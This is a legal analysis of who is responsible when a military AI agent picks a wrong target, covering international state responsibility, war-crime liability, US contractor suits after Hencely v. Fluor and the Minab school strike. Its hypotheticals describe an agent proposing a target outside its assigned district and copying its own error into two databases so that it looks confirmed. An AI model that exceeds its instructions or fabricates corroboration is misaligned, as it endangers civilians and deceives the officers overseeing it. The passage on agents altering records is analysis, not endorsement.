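An AI agent will sometimes choose the wrong target, however carefully an army tests and supervises it. If civilians die, the first question under international law is whether the state that attacked them is responsible. The main rules are in 59 articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, completed. Courts and governments treat most of these articles as customary law, although they are not a treaty.

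Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct breaches one of its international obligations and is attributable to it, meaning that the conduct legally counts as the state's own. Attribution is easy when an AI system is treated as a weapon, but some deaths may then breach no obligation. Treating the system as a contractor can make attribution harder.

### Whose conduct counts as the state's

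Four of the articles matter most for military AI:

- Article 4 covers state organs, meaning any person or body that has this status under national law. Soldiers, ministries and courts are all organs.
- Article 5 covers people and entities outside the state that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority. A private railway company with police powers acts for the state when its guards arrest a passenger, but not when it sells tickets.
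- Article 7 makes the state responsible for organs and Article 5 bodies even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, provided they act in their official capacity.
- Article 8 covers people or groups who in fact act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.

The rule in Article 7 predates the articles. In 1914 two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, failed, took him to their barracks and shot him. Nobody had ordered the murder, but an arbitration commission later held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their military status and the means it gave them.

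Article 91 of Additional Protocol I sets a separate rule for armed forces. It makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", including acts against orders. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it did join a 1907 Hague convention that contains the same rule, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) regards the rule as customary international law. Many lawyers think it covers even soldiers' private crimes.

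Article 8 is much harder to satisfy. In 1986 the ICJ ruled on abuses by the contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and armed. It refused to attribute the abuses to the United States without proof that the US government had effective control of the operations in which they happened. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, overall control, which a state meets if it helps to plan, supervise and pay for a group's operations. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, favours the looser test for armed groups that use AI, because opaque software makes it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a particular violation. But the ICJ rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007, so effective control is still the usual standard.

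Paragraph 7 of the Montreux Document, in the ICRC's text, applies these rules to private military and security companies. It lists four situations in which the state that hires a company is responsible for what the company's staff do:

| Situation in paragraph 7 | Matching rule | Example with an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| The state has incorporated the staff into its regular armed forces | Article 4 | The company's engineers serve as reserve officers (the US Army commissioned four technology executives in 2025) |
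| The staff belong to an organised force or unit under a command responsible to the state | Article 4, and Article 91 of the protocol | A general commands a team of company engineers as part of a combat unit |
| Law or regulation formally authorises the staff to do what state organs normally do | Article 5 | A regulation lets the company run a targeting cell |
| The state specifically instructed the conduct or had effective control over it | Article 8 | An officer tells the company's engineers to locate a particular missile launcher |

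### A building outside the district

Suppose an army pays a company for the use of an AI agent, which the company runs on its own servers. An officer tells the agent to propose targets in the northern district of an enemy city. The agent proposes a building 400 metres south of the district boundary and describes it as a command post. The officer approves the target eight seconds later without looking at a map. The building is a block of flats with no military use, and the strike kills 12 civilians.

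### The agent as equipment

If the agent is army equipment, lawyers ask what soldiers did with it. The officer is a state organ and approved the strike, so the strike is an act of the state under Article 4, even though the agent ignored its instructions. The strike would still be an act of the state if the officer had no permission to approve targets outside the district, because Article 7 covers officials who exceed their authority.

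The state probably breached an obligation too. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify a target, and comparing the building's coordinates with the boundary would have taken moments. Leaving the district was an obvious sign that something had gone wrong, though it did not itself violate the law of war.

The officer, however, hardly exercised any judgement. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that attribution depends on human conduct that contributed to the breach. An officer who cannot realistically assess a recommendation may contribute very little. In that case Boutin would rely on the decision to deploy the agent, because the people who made that decision could have asked about the agent's limits and decided how much human control it needed. They are normally state organs too, so the state remains responsible. Boutin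 concludes that military AI leaves no gap in state responsibility.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, reaches the same conclusion more directly. On this view, nobody has to prove that a particular person caused the harm, because the law assigns an organ's acts to the state, and a commander is always responsible for authorising a weapon's use. The disagreement about causation makes little difference to whether the state is responsible for the 12 deaths, because omissions count as conduct under the articles and the officer did not check a map.

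However, some of the people who shape an agent's output work for its supplier. Mouratidi cites a concern that constant retraining and updating may fragment responsibility for decisions among government staff. A decision shared by 20 officials is still attributable to the state, since all of them act for it, but attribution becomes a problem if an engineer at the supplier made the decisive mistake.

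### A contractor with public authority

The nomination can also be treated as the work of a contractor, the company that runs the agent. In that case, Article 5 applies only if national law empowered the company to exercise governmental authority. International law has no fixed list of governmental functions, but choosing what an army bombs would surely count as one.

It is harder to show that the law empowered the company. An ordinary purchase contract is probably not enough, because national law has to authorise the company specifically to exercise public authority. The Montreux Document likewise refers to formal authorisation by law or regulation. Perversely, the more strictly a state reserves targeting for its own officials, the harder it is to show that its law gave the job to a company. A government that broke its own outsourcing rules could therefore cite them in its defence.

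If a law did empower the company, Article 5 would protect the victims well. They would not need to show that the army controlled the nomination, because Article 5 applies even to bodies that use their own discretion. Article 7 would also apply because the company was doing its official job, though badly, so the state could not avoid responsibility by citing the district boundary.

### A contractor under instructions

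Without such a law, the victims' lawyers would have to use Article 8. The officer instructed the company's agent to propose targets in the northern district, and nobody told it to nominate a building to the south. Article 7 doesn't help, because it doesn't cover people who merely act on a state's instructions. In general, a state that gives lawful instructions to private people does not assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. The government could therefore argue that it had asked for lawful targets in the northern district, and that the company alone was responsible for nominating a block of flats outside it.

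The victims' lawyers could reply that a state can still be responsible for unauthorised conduct if it was incidental to the mission rather than clearly beyond it. A nomination 400 metres over the line, for the same officer and the same operation, looks incidental. The government would have a better argument that the conduct went beyond the mission if the agent had started nominating buildings in a neutral country.

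They could also argue that the army had effective control of the operation, in which case it would not matter that the agent ignored particular instructions. But the government could answer that its officers did not know how the agent ranked buildings or what the company had changed in the last update. The opacity of the software, which worries critics of military AI, would then help the state's defence. A government that hired human guards and gave them daily orders would find it harder to deny control.

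The government still cannot deny responsibility for the strike itself, because the officer who approved the target is a state organ however lawyers classify the agent. It can deny responsibility only for the target's nomination, which matters in two situations.

In one case, the officer checks the nomination properly and has good reason to believe it, but an engineer at the company has carelessly relabelled a street of flats as military buildings. If the engineer's carelessness is attributed only to the company, the state may have done nothing wrong.

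In the other case, no officer approves anything. Suppose the company's own staff run the agent and launch the drones, under instructions to attack military targets in the northern district, and the drones hit the same flats. The government can now use the Article 8 defence to deny responsibility for the whole attack. It would have had no such defence if soldiers had launched the drones.

Treating AI like a contractor can therefore narrow state responsibility, especially when soldiers have little involvement. States that want contractor rules for AI could prevent this by passing a law that treats any contractor's work on targeting as an act of the armed forces, a rule the Montreux Document does not establish.

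Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for conduct afterwards, if it acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own. The ICJ applied this idea to the militants who seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, because Iran's leaders had endorsed the seizure and decided to prolong it. If a government announced the strike on the flats as its own success, it would find it hard to blame the company later.

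### Can software be a "person or entity"?

So far the contractor has been the company. The AI agent itself is probably neither a person nor an entity under present law. Articles 4 and 5 refer to a "person or entity", and although that phrase could be read to include software, the Commission's commentary requires an action or omission by a human being or a group. The entities it discusses are bodies such as companies and public agencies. Article 8 is narrower still, because it refers to a "person or group of persons".

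Boutin considers whether lawyers could one day apply Article 8 to far more autonomous AI by treating the system as an agent acting on the state's instructions. Boutin thinks this would solve the problem of attribution but would also support the idea that machines have moral agency or legal personality. The limits of Article 8 would apply too. Boutin suggests that Article 7 might cover a system that exceeded its instructions, but it currently applies only to state organs and bodies with public authority.

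Pacholska would use Article 4 instead, for hypothetical weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework. The state would be responsible for such a weapon much as it is for a soldier, but the weapon would gain no rights or moral status. This approach has limited textual support. The Commission's commentary often mentions "organs or agents", and in 1949 the ICJ defined an agent of the United Nations broadly, as any person through whom the organisation acts. Pacholska presents the approach as a proposal for changing the law, since no state or court has used it.

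The proposal is meant to be fair to commanders. It seems harsh to blame a commander for the failure of an extremely complex weapon that passed its legal review and that the commander used in the conditions it was tested for. Under Pacholska's rule, the state could be responsible without anyone having to find fault with the commander.

Calling an AI system an agent could thus widen or narrow state responsibility. If the system exceeded its instructions, the state would still be responsible under Article 4 but could cite that as a defence under Article 8.

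### Deaths without a breach

Weapons rules avoid most of these problems, because the people who field and use a weapon are usually soldiers. But under the International Law Commission's articles, a state is responsible for harm its forces cause only if the act that caused it broke international law. The articles themselves don't require intent or carelessness, so whether fault matters depends on the rule the state is accused of breaking.

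Pacholska illustrates this with an army base whose defence system can recognise approaching people as threats. One night, villagers fleeing an armed group run towards the base, carrying machetes to protect themselves. They ignore lights and loudspeaker warnings, and the system marks them as a possible target. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to look and orders the attack after they confirm that the group seems hostile. In another, a fully autonomous system fires by itself.

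The villagers die in both versions of the case. Pacholska finds a violation when the system fires alone, because the army did not do everything feasible to verify the target. When the sentries confirm the threat, and assuming no other precaution was possible, Pacholska thinks the commander made an honest and reasonable mistake that broke no rule.

Some legal authority supports this view. In 2005 a claims commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property in Ethiopia, but rejected the claim because the evidence did not suggest that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the High Court in London described the principle of distinction as a ban on "intentional attacks against civilians", although the case was mainly about other matters. Under American and New Zealand military manuals, commanders are judged by the information they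 had at the time.

Other scholars disagree. They point out that intent appears in Additional Protocol I's definition of the war crime of attacking civilians, but not in its basic rule against such attacks. If the basic rule does not require intent, a mistaken attack breaches it even when nobody is to blame. The case law is too sparse to settle the question.

In a variation of the case, the block of flats stands inside the northern district, and the officer spends two hours on it instead of eight seconds. Drone video shows men coming and going. Two databases list a command post at the address, but only because the agent misread an old report and copied its mistake into both. The strike is plainly the state's act, but if the officer could not have discovered the mistake, the state may not have breached any rule.

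As Pacholska says, the gap comes from the law of war, not from AI, and the result would be the same if a human analyst had misread the report. But AI could widen the gap in practice. An agent that writes to databases as well as reading them can make its own mistakes look as if a second source had confirmed them, so an officer who checks carefully will have more reason to trust the wrong answer.

However, a government could not call every such failure unforeseeable. OpenAI and other developers have published reports of such incidents, so an army that never tests whether its agent alters records has arguably failed to take precautions before the officer begins work.

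### Malfunctions

Governments may also blame a malfunction. Under Article 23, force majeure excuses a state if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to comply with the law. According to Pacholska, lawyers usually treat simple mechanical failures as force majeure. If a missile's fin snaps and the missile falls on a house, the state that fired it may have an excuse. It loses the excuse if its own conduct contributed to the situation or if it had assumed the risk.

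A bad target nomination fits Article 23 poorly. The agent's software may have run exactly as built, and the officer was free to reject the target, so the state could still have complied. A state that fields an agent it knows to be unpredictable has also arguably assumed the risk.

States may still be tempted to blame technical error. In 2021 UN experts on Yemen criticised the Saudi-led coalition because its investigators often blamed civilian deaths on "technical error", yet the coalition did not appear to change its procedures. Pacholska leaves open whether false intelligence from an AI system is a technical error or a mistake of fact, but warns against treating every AI failure as a technical error.

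Under strict liability, the state would have to pay whether or not anyone was careless. International law has no general rule like this for a state's objects, but it has one for space objects that cause damage on the ground. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed compensation and the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars. Boutin thinks states should discuss strict liability for military AI, which would require new rules. It would help the families in the two-hour case, who probably could not prove fault. But the countries that use military AI most would have to pay the most, so they have little reason to agree.

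### The duty to ensure respect

Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions requires states to respect the conventions and ensure respect for them "in all circumstances". A state can breach this duty even if a contractor's acts are not attributable to it. Paragraph 3 of the Montreux Document applies the duty to states that hire military or security companies.

The contras case shows why a separate duty is useful. The *Commentary on Part I of the Montreux Document* (2015) cites the ICJ's finding that the United States was obliged not to encourage the contras to violate the law of war. The court did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, but found that it had encouraged violations by giving the contras a manual on guerrilla warfare.

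The same approach could work if a government used Article 8 to deny responsibility for the nomination of the flats. Lawyers would then examine the army's own conduct. They would ask whether it had tested that the agent stays inside a district, whether the agent had crossed boundaries before and officers had ignored it, and whether the contract required the company to announce updates.

In Boutin's view, the duty begins when a state develops or buys a system. The state has to test what it buys, ask suppliers for the information it needs, and refuse systems that it cannot use lawfully. Trade secrets and technical complexity do not excuse a failure to do so. A breach does not require damage, so a state could violate the duty before the system hurts anyone. On Boutin's reading, the secrecy of proprietary models, which the US Air Force has complained about, is a reason not to use them for targeting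 rather than a defence if they fail.

This duty is weaker than attribution because it requires diligence rather than success, and the state is responsible only for its own failure to prevent the violation. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, a breach of the similar duty in the Genocide Convention. It awarded no compensation because nobody had shown that Serbia would have prevented the killings by meeting that duty. A government that neglected to test its agent might likewise argue that a test would have missed the fault.

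Under Article 16, a state is also responsible if it knowingly helps another commit a wrongful act. In Boutin's example, one country sends AI-generated target proposals to an ally, which attacks without checking them properly. The sender becomes responsible once it knows what the ally is doing, for instance because the same mistakes keep happening. Zigane argues that American aid to Israel already appears to meet the conditions of Article 16. The United States rejects a wider reading of Common Article 1 under which states would have to make their allies comply.

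A state responsible for a violation must stop it, give assurances that it won't happen again where appropriate, and make reparation. For the AI agent, that could mean withdrawing the faulty version and compensating the 12 families. But the families usually cannot bring a claim in an international court, and another state can bring a case before the ICJ only if the attacking state has accepted the court's jurisdiction. Zigane notes that any state may object to serious breaches of the law of war and respond with lawful measures, such as suspending exports of autonomous weapons or cutting off access to the digital infrastructure they need. Governments have been reluctant to do so, partly because of alliances and the money they make from selling arms.

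## Can commanders, companies or anyone else be held to account?

If the state accepts responsibility for the 12 deaths outside the district, it may have to compensate the families, but this punishes nobody and costs the agent's supplier nothing. Criminal courts can punish the officer who approved the target, and perhaps that officer's superiors, but convictions are hard to get because a war crime requires a guilty state of mind. Civil courts can make the supplier pay, but this is also hard because American law protects military suppliers that followed the government's instructions.

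### What the officer knew

*The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) describes three states of mind that can make someone guilty of a war crime involving an autonomous weapon. The person may intend the crime, know that it is virtually certain, or know that it could happen and go ahead anyway, which is recklessness. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. Customary law is sometimes broader. In 2003 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, and held that recklessness, but not negligence, was enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

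The same distinctions apply to an officer who approves an AI agent's proposals:

| What the officer knew about the block of flats | State of mind | War crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that it was civilian and wanted to hit it | Intent | Yes |
| Was virtually certain that it was civilian | Knowledge | Yes |
| Knew that the agent often mislabelled buildings, but did not check | Recklessness | Perhaps under customary law, probably not under the Rome Statute |
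| Never thought about the risk, though a careful officer would have | Negligence | No |
| Checked for two hours and found nothing wrong | Honest, reasonable mistake | No |

The officer in the hypothetical case spent eight seconds on the target and didn't open a map. That was careless, but probably not a war crime unless the officer knew that the agent tended to make such errors. As Heller points out, an honest mistake rules out a war crime even if it is grossly negligent. For example, a soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance genuinely believing it is a tank has not committed a war crime.

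Armies can punish carelessness under their own codes. American military law, for example, makes negligent dereliction of duty an offence. But the penalties are often light. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members, through measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but brought no criminal charges. It punished nobody for a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

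Critics of autonomous weapons call this kind of outcome an accountability gap. Heller agrees that the gap exists but argues that it is the same for human soldiers. If wind blows a bomb aimed at a military base into a nearby town, the bombardier isn't a criminal either. On this view, the important question is whether machines will make such mistakes more often than people, and Heller expects them eventually to make fewer.

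That is a fair comparison for a single mistake. But if AI greatly increases the number of strikes, the number of deaths that nobody is held to account for could still rise. The agent also makes it easier to claim that a mistake was honest. An officer who chose the flats without help would have to explain why they looked like a command post, while an officer who approved the agent's proposal can cite what the agent showed on the screen.

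Another concern is that so many people contribute to an AI-assisted strike that prosecutors will not be able to identify who is guilty. Heller replies that the system's records should show who gave which instruction, and that a larger group can even help prosecutors, because only one person in it needs to have known of the problem. In Heller's example, an autonomous weapon kills police officers because it cannot tell their uniforms from soldiers'. The military officer who launched it did not know this, but the programmer had seen the problem in testing, so a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

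This is less certain than Heller suggests, because an accomplice normally has to assist somebody else's crime, and the officer committed none. Prosecutors might have to argue that the programmer committed the crime through an innocent officer. The Rome Statute allows that argument, but knowing about a flaw in the software may not amount to the intent and knowledge the statute requires.

### Commanders and company managers

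Commanders can also be criminally responsible for crimes their subordinates commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, this superior responsibility requires that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known that they were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or bring the culprits to justice. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so it is easier to prove than the officer's own guilt. For civilian superiors, such as managers at an AI company, prosecutors must show that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

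Superior responsibility applies only when a subordinate commits a crime. If the officer who approved the flats as a target was merely careless, the officer committed no war crime, and the general who let officers approve targets in eight seconds can't be held responsible as a superior. Prosecutors would have to charge the general directly and prove at least recklessness.

Prosecutors may not need to identify the subordinate by name. Heller cites a ruling in the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander. It held that showing the culprits belonged to a group under the superior's control is enough. Suppose one of a company's 30 programmers deliberately made the agent label flats as military buildings. A manager who controlled the whole group and ignored clear signs of this could be guilty even if nobody found out which programmer did it. But the subordinate's guilt still matters. Appeal judges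 acquitted Orić in 2008, partly because the trial judges had not established that the one subordinate they identified was criminally responsible.

### Could the agent count as a subordinate?

Nearly all scholars think superior responsibility requires a human subordinate. Heller names two exceptions, Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who wrote about autonomous cyber weapons in 2020. They believe such a system can have the state of mind a war crime requires, and they would hold its commander responsible.

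Buchan and Tsagourias's approach would punish some carelessness that present law does not. Suppose the agent had strayed outside its district twice in the week before the strike, and the colonel in charge had received the reports but not read them. The colonel was unaware of the risk and so was not reckless, and the officer who approved the flats as a target committed no war crime. If the agent counted as a subordinate, the colonel could be guilty because a competent colonel would have known of the risk. The colonel also had effective control over the agent, probably more than over a soldier, since an operator can restrict software or switch it off. Their approach would also treat some programmers outside the chain of command as commanders, because effective control does not have to be exclusive.

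The main objection is that the agent would have to commit a crime, which is possible only if software can intend or know things in the sense criminal law requires. Critics also object that a commander cannot punish a machine, but this objection is weaker because the commander could withdraw the agent and report the fault instead. A more serious problem is that it would be unfair to make a colonel a war criminal for being careless about software but not for being equally careless about a missile's faulty guidance.

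States could make it a military offence for a commander to supervise an AI system negligently if civilians die as a result. That would bring most of the benefit without attributing a guilty mind to software. Commanders would have to provide the supervision that contractor rules require, while the system would still legally be equipment, as it is under weapons rules.

### Suppliers that follow specifications

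The families could also sue the company that supplied the agent. If the company is American, they would probably rely on the tort law of a US state, which lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products or careless services. Federal law overrides, or "preempts", some of these claims when the customer is the military. The US Supreme Court set the main limits in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which concerned equipment, and *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), which concerned services.

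In *Boyle*, a Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia during training, and its pilot drowned. The pilot's father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. But the government's contract required it to open outward. The Court reasoned that nobody can sue the government for choosing a helicopter design, so state law should not penalise the manufacturer for building the design the government chose. A supplier has a defence against such a claim if it can show that:

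1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The supplier generally has no such defence if the government bought a stock model or if the specifications didn't cover the defect. In the Court's example, a contract for an air conditioner specifies only how much cooling the unit must provide. The manufacturer can meet both the contract and a state's safety rules, so it has to obey both.

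### Hencely v. Fluor

On Veterans Day 2016, Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan. The attack killed five people and wounded 17. Nayeb worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, a large military contractor. The military knew about his past involvement with the Taliban but approved him under a policy of hiring Afghans. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, confronted Nayeb before he could reach a larger crowd. Hencely suffered permanent brain injuries and sued Fluor.

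An Army investigation found Fluor primarily responsible. Fluor's staff were supposed to keep Nayeb in constant view whenever he left his work site, but they relied on a sign-out system that another Afghan employee ran. On the day of the attack, nobody noticed for nearly an hour that Nayeb was missing. He had also built the bomb with tools he did not need for his job.

Lower courts nevertheless rejected the suit because the Fourth Circuit barred wartime claims against contractors whose work was part of combat activities under military command. On 22 April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court overturned this rule by six to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that federal law did not override Hencely's claims where the government had "neither ordered nor authorized" what Fluor did.

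The majority said *Boyle* did not directly govern the case, because Fluor had a performance contract to carry out work and the helicopter manufacturer had a procurement contract to supply goods, but it did not base its decision on that difference. It cited *Yearsley*, a 1940 case in which a company built dikes on the Missouri River for the government and washed away part of a landowner's property. That company was protected because it had done what the government asked. Fluor's position was different because the government had asked it to run services on the base but had not told it to leave Nayeb unsupervised.

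Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, argued in dissent that the Constitution leaves war to the federal government alone. At trial, Fluor would probably blame the military for letting Nayeb onto the base, and its lawyers could demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders. The dissenters also worried that contractors in a war zone would have to weigh what commanders needed against what a jury might decide years later.

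The decision also displaced similar rules in other circuits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). These include the rule that the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, used in 2009 to end a suit by Iraqis against contractors over abuse at Abu Ghraib. Congress could restore some of the contractors' protection from lawsuits by statute, as it did for contractors that test atomic weapons.

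### A commercial AI model as a product or a service

No court has decided how *Boyle* and *Hencely* apply to a military AI model, so the following is inference.

If the army bought the agent as a product, the supplier would need the *Boyle* defence. A general-purpose model looks much like an off-the-shelf product, because the Pentagon never wrote precise specifications for it. The supplier might still argue that officials approved the model by testing and reordering it. At least one appeals court has accepted a similar argument about reordered equipment, but it required officials to have known about the defect.

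The company would have a better case if the army had ordered a special version. Suppose the specification told the company to label any building with three military trucks outside as a possible command post, and the agent followed that rule when it labelled the flats. The company would meet the first two conditions. But if its own tests had shown that the rule often picked out soldiers' family homes, it would lose the defence unless it had warned the army.

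Courts have also not settled whether software counts as a product in tort law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product-liability claim over a chatbot app go ahead to the extent that it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas the app expressed. Other courts may treat a targeting agent as a service if its supplier runs and updates it.

For a service, *Hencely* is the closer precedent, and a court would have to identify whose decision caused the harm. If an engineer at the company relabelled a street by mistake, the families could probably sue, because nobody in the government ordered the change. If an officer told the company to lower the agent's confidence threshold from 90 to 60 per cent to get more targets, and that put the flats on the list, the company would probably be protected.

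The company could also argue that the suit challenges the military's own decision to approve the strike, and the majority in *Hencely* left room for preemption in such cases. The families could answer that their suit is about the labeling error, which the officer did not make. But the court might still have to examine whether the officer should have noticed the error, the kind of inquiry the dissenters feared.

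So whether the agent is a product or a service may matter less than one would expect. In both cases, the supplier is safest from liability when the government made the harmful choice. This is a problem for good governance because weapons rules and contractor rules both encourage the government to give precise instructions, and the more precise the instructions are, the more easily the company can avoid liability. Victims usually cannot sue the government instead.

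### Would "any lawful use" protect the supplier?

The Pentagon now wants an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts, and a supplier might argue that this term authorises whatever happens when the military uses its model. No court has decided the question, but the argument seems weak when the supplier itself made the mistake, because the term lets the armed forces use the model for many purposes but doesn't specify how the company should build or run it. Similarly, an air conditioner's manufacturer is still responsible for faulty wiring even if the buyer reserved the right to install it in any room.

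The contract term could help the company if the harm came from how the army chose to use the model. Suppose the company had warned that the model was unreliable at identifying buildings, and the army used it for this anyway. Because the company had no contractual right to forbid that use, a court might well treat the choice as the army's own.

A contract could go further and tell the company's agent to find targets by any lawful means. The company might then claim that the government had authorised all the agent's choices. But Fluor also had some freedom in how it supervised its workers, and the majority still asked whether the government had authorised the particular failures. Congress could settle the matter by statute. The Congressional Research Service describes one option, which is to protect only contractors that follow specific government commands, not those that use their own discretion.

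### What foreign victims would face

Hencely was an American soldier, and an Army report blamed the contractor. The families of the 12 would have a much harder time. If the attacking army were American, the families could not sue the US government, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise from wartime combat or in a foreign country. The Supreme Court's *Cisco* decision also prevents them from suing under the Alien Tort Statute, as the Abu Ghraib plaintiffs had done.

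Injured people can still sue under state tort law after *Hencely*, but a judge would first have to decide which country's law applied. Many American states use the law of the place where the injury happened. In *Hencely*, that could have been Afghan law as it stood in 2016, which the dissenters thought would be hard even to identify. The majority replied that American courts have long decided cases under foreign law. Courts have applied Iraqi or Afghan law in some suits against military contractors.

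The families would then have to prove what went wrong. The agent's records might be classified, and its code and training data might be trade secrets. The government can invoke the state-secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court, and judges sometimes refuse to hear cases that would require them to second-guess military decisions. If the families won, state law could help them. The dissent in *Hencely* noted that, under South Carolina law, Fluor might have to pay all the compensatory damages even if the military was partly to blame.

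Without a successful suit, victims and their families could expect at most a voluntary payment from the United States. After the Kunduz hospital attack, the military gave about $6,000 to the family of each person killed.

### Crootof's "war torts"

Rebecca Crootof proposed war torts in 2016 to cover serious harm caused by autonomous weapons when no one has the mental state required for a war crime. In a 2022 article, she extended the idea to all weapons. States would have to pay for the civilian harm they cause in armed conflict, whether or not they broke the law. Paying would not protect an officer who intended to kill civilians from prosecution for war crimes.

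This is a form of strict liability, so the 12 families could claim compensation even if nobody had been careless. They also would not need to know whether the mistake came from the officer, the agent or an engineer.

War torts would also give governments a financial reason to be careful. Suppose checking a target properly costs $100, and these checks prevent one civilian death for every 1,000 targets. Each life saved then costs $100,000. A government that pays $6,000 per death would save money by skipping the checks, but if it owed $1 million per death, it would save money by doing them. Governments could also write contracts that require careless suppliers to reimburse them, which would put pressure on suppliers without victims' families having to sue them.

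The proposal has serious problems. A country defending itself against an invasion would have to pay compensation for civilians it killed lawfully, perhaps while struggling to pay its soldiers. Rich countries might come to regard the payments as an ordinary cost of war. Somebody would also have to verify thousands of claims, many from places investigators cannot reach.

### The Minab school

The strike on the primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how hard it is to establish responsibility. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian harm, puts the death toll at at least 157, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 168, and some counts exceed 170.

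The most formal finding so far came in September, when the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime. That standard is lower than the one for a criminal conviction, and the finding is not legally binding. According to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. But whoever aimed at the building may not have known it was a school. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

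Reports differ on which crime the mission named. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) quotes it as "launching an indiscriminate attack", while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The second crime would probably be hard to prove against an officer who honestly believed the building was still part of the military base next door.

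Most of what the public knows about the cause of the strike comes from unnamed sources. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* cites people briefed on the military's preliminary findings, who said the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a military target in data it sent to Central Command. Satellite images showed three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note was missed and the military's systems did not share information properly. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who allege that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

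These accounts can all be true, but they have different legal consequences. The people who approved the target may have made an honest mistake if the analyst's note never reached them. If senior officers knew that the records were years out of date and told staff to go ahead without checking, prosecutors could argue that those officers were reckless. The case against them might then be stronger than the case against whoever gave the final approval.

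AI's role in the strike has not been officially established. The Decoder says that Claude, working within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, but this figure does not show whether the school was one of them. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. According to Futurism, officials called the strike "human error" regardless of how the target was selected. In October David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had not published its findings.

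Even if a person made the final mistake, Maven's speed may have contributed to it. Witnesses similarly told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

A lawsuit against one of the software suppliers would depend on details that are still secret. If the software displayed clear warnings and officers ignored them, its supplier would have a strong defence. If the analyst's note was lost because two systems were not connected, a court would need to know whether a company had promised to connect them or the government had decided not to.

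The Pentagon began its investigation in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school site, but the administration had still not directly accepted blame. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month, and on 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to say by 26 October when they would be published. As of 23 October, nearly eight months after the strike, the Pentagon had not announced a publication date, and nobody had publicly been held responsible for the deaths.

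## Who decides what the AI may be used for?

Lawsuits and investigations come after a strike, but somebody has to decide beforehand which jobs the military may give an AI model. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over that decision in public and then in court. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything lawful, and Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses. Who gets to decide depends partly on whether a model is more like a weapon, a contractor or a soldier, because the three differ in whether they can refuse a task.

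### Weapons, contractors and soldiers

A weapon does not decline a task, and no army would accept a rifle that fired only at targets its manufacturer approved of. Many missiles have a mechanism that keeps the warhead from arming until the missile is a safe distance from the launcher, but the buyer ordered that mechanism and knows when it will prevent arming.

A contractor may decline work that its contract does not cover. A company hired to guard a warehouse, for example, does not have to guard a convoy. In many US government contracts, officials can order changes within the general scope of the work, and the company must make them even if the price has not been settled. The standard clause for commercial products and services instead requires both sides to agree to any change. But the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make a company accept orders that national defence requires.

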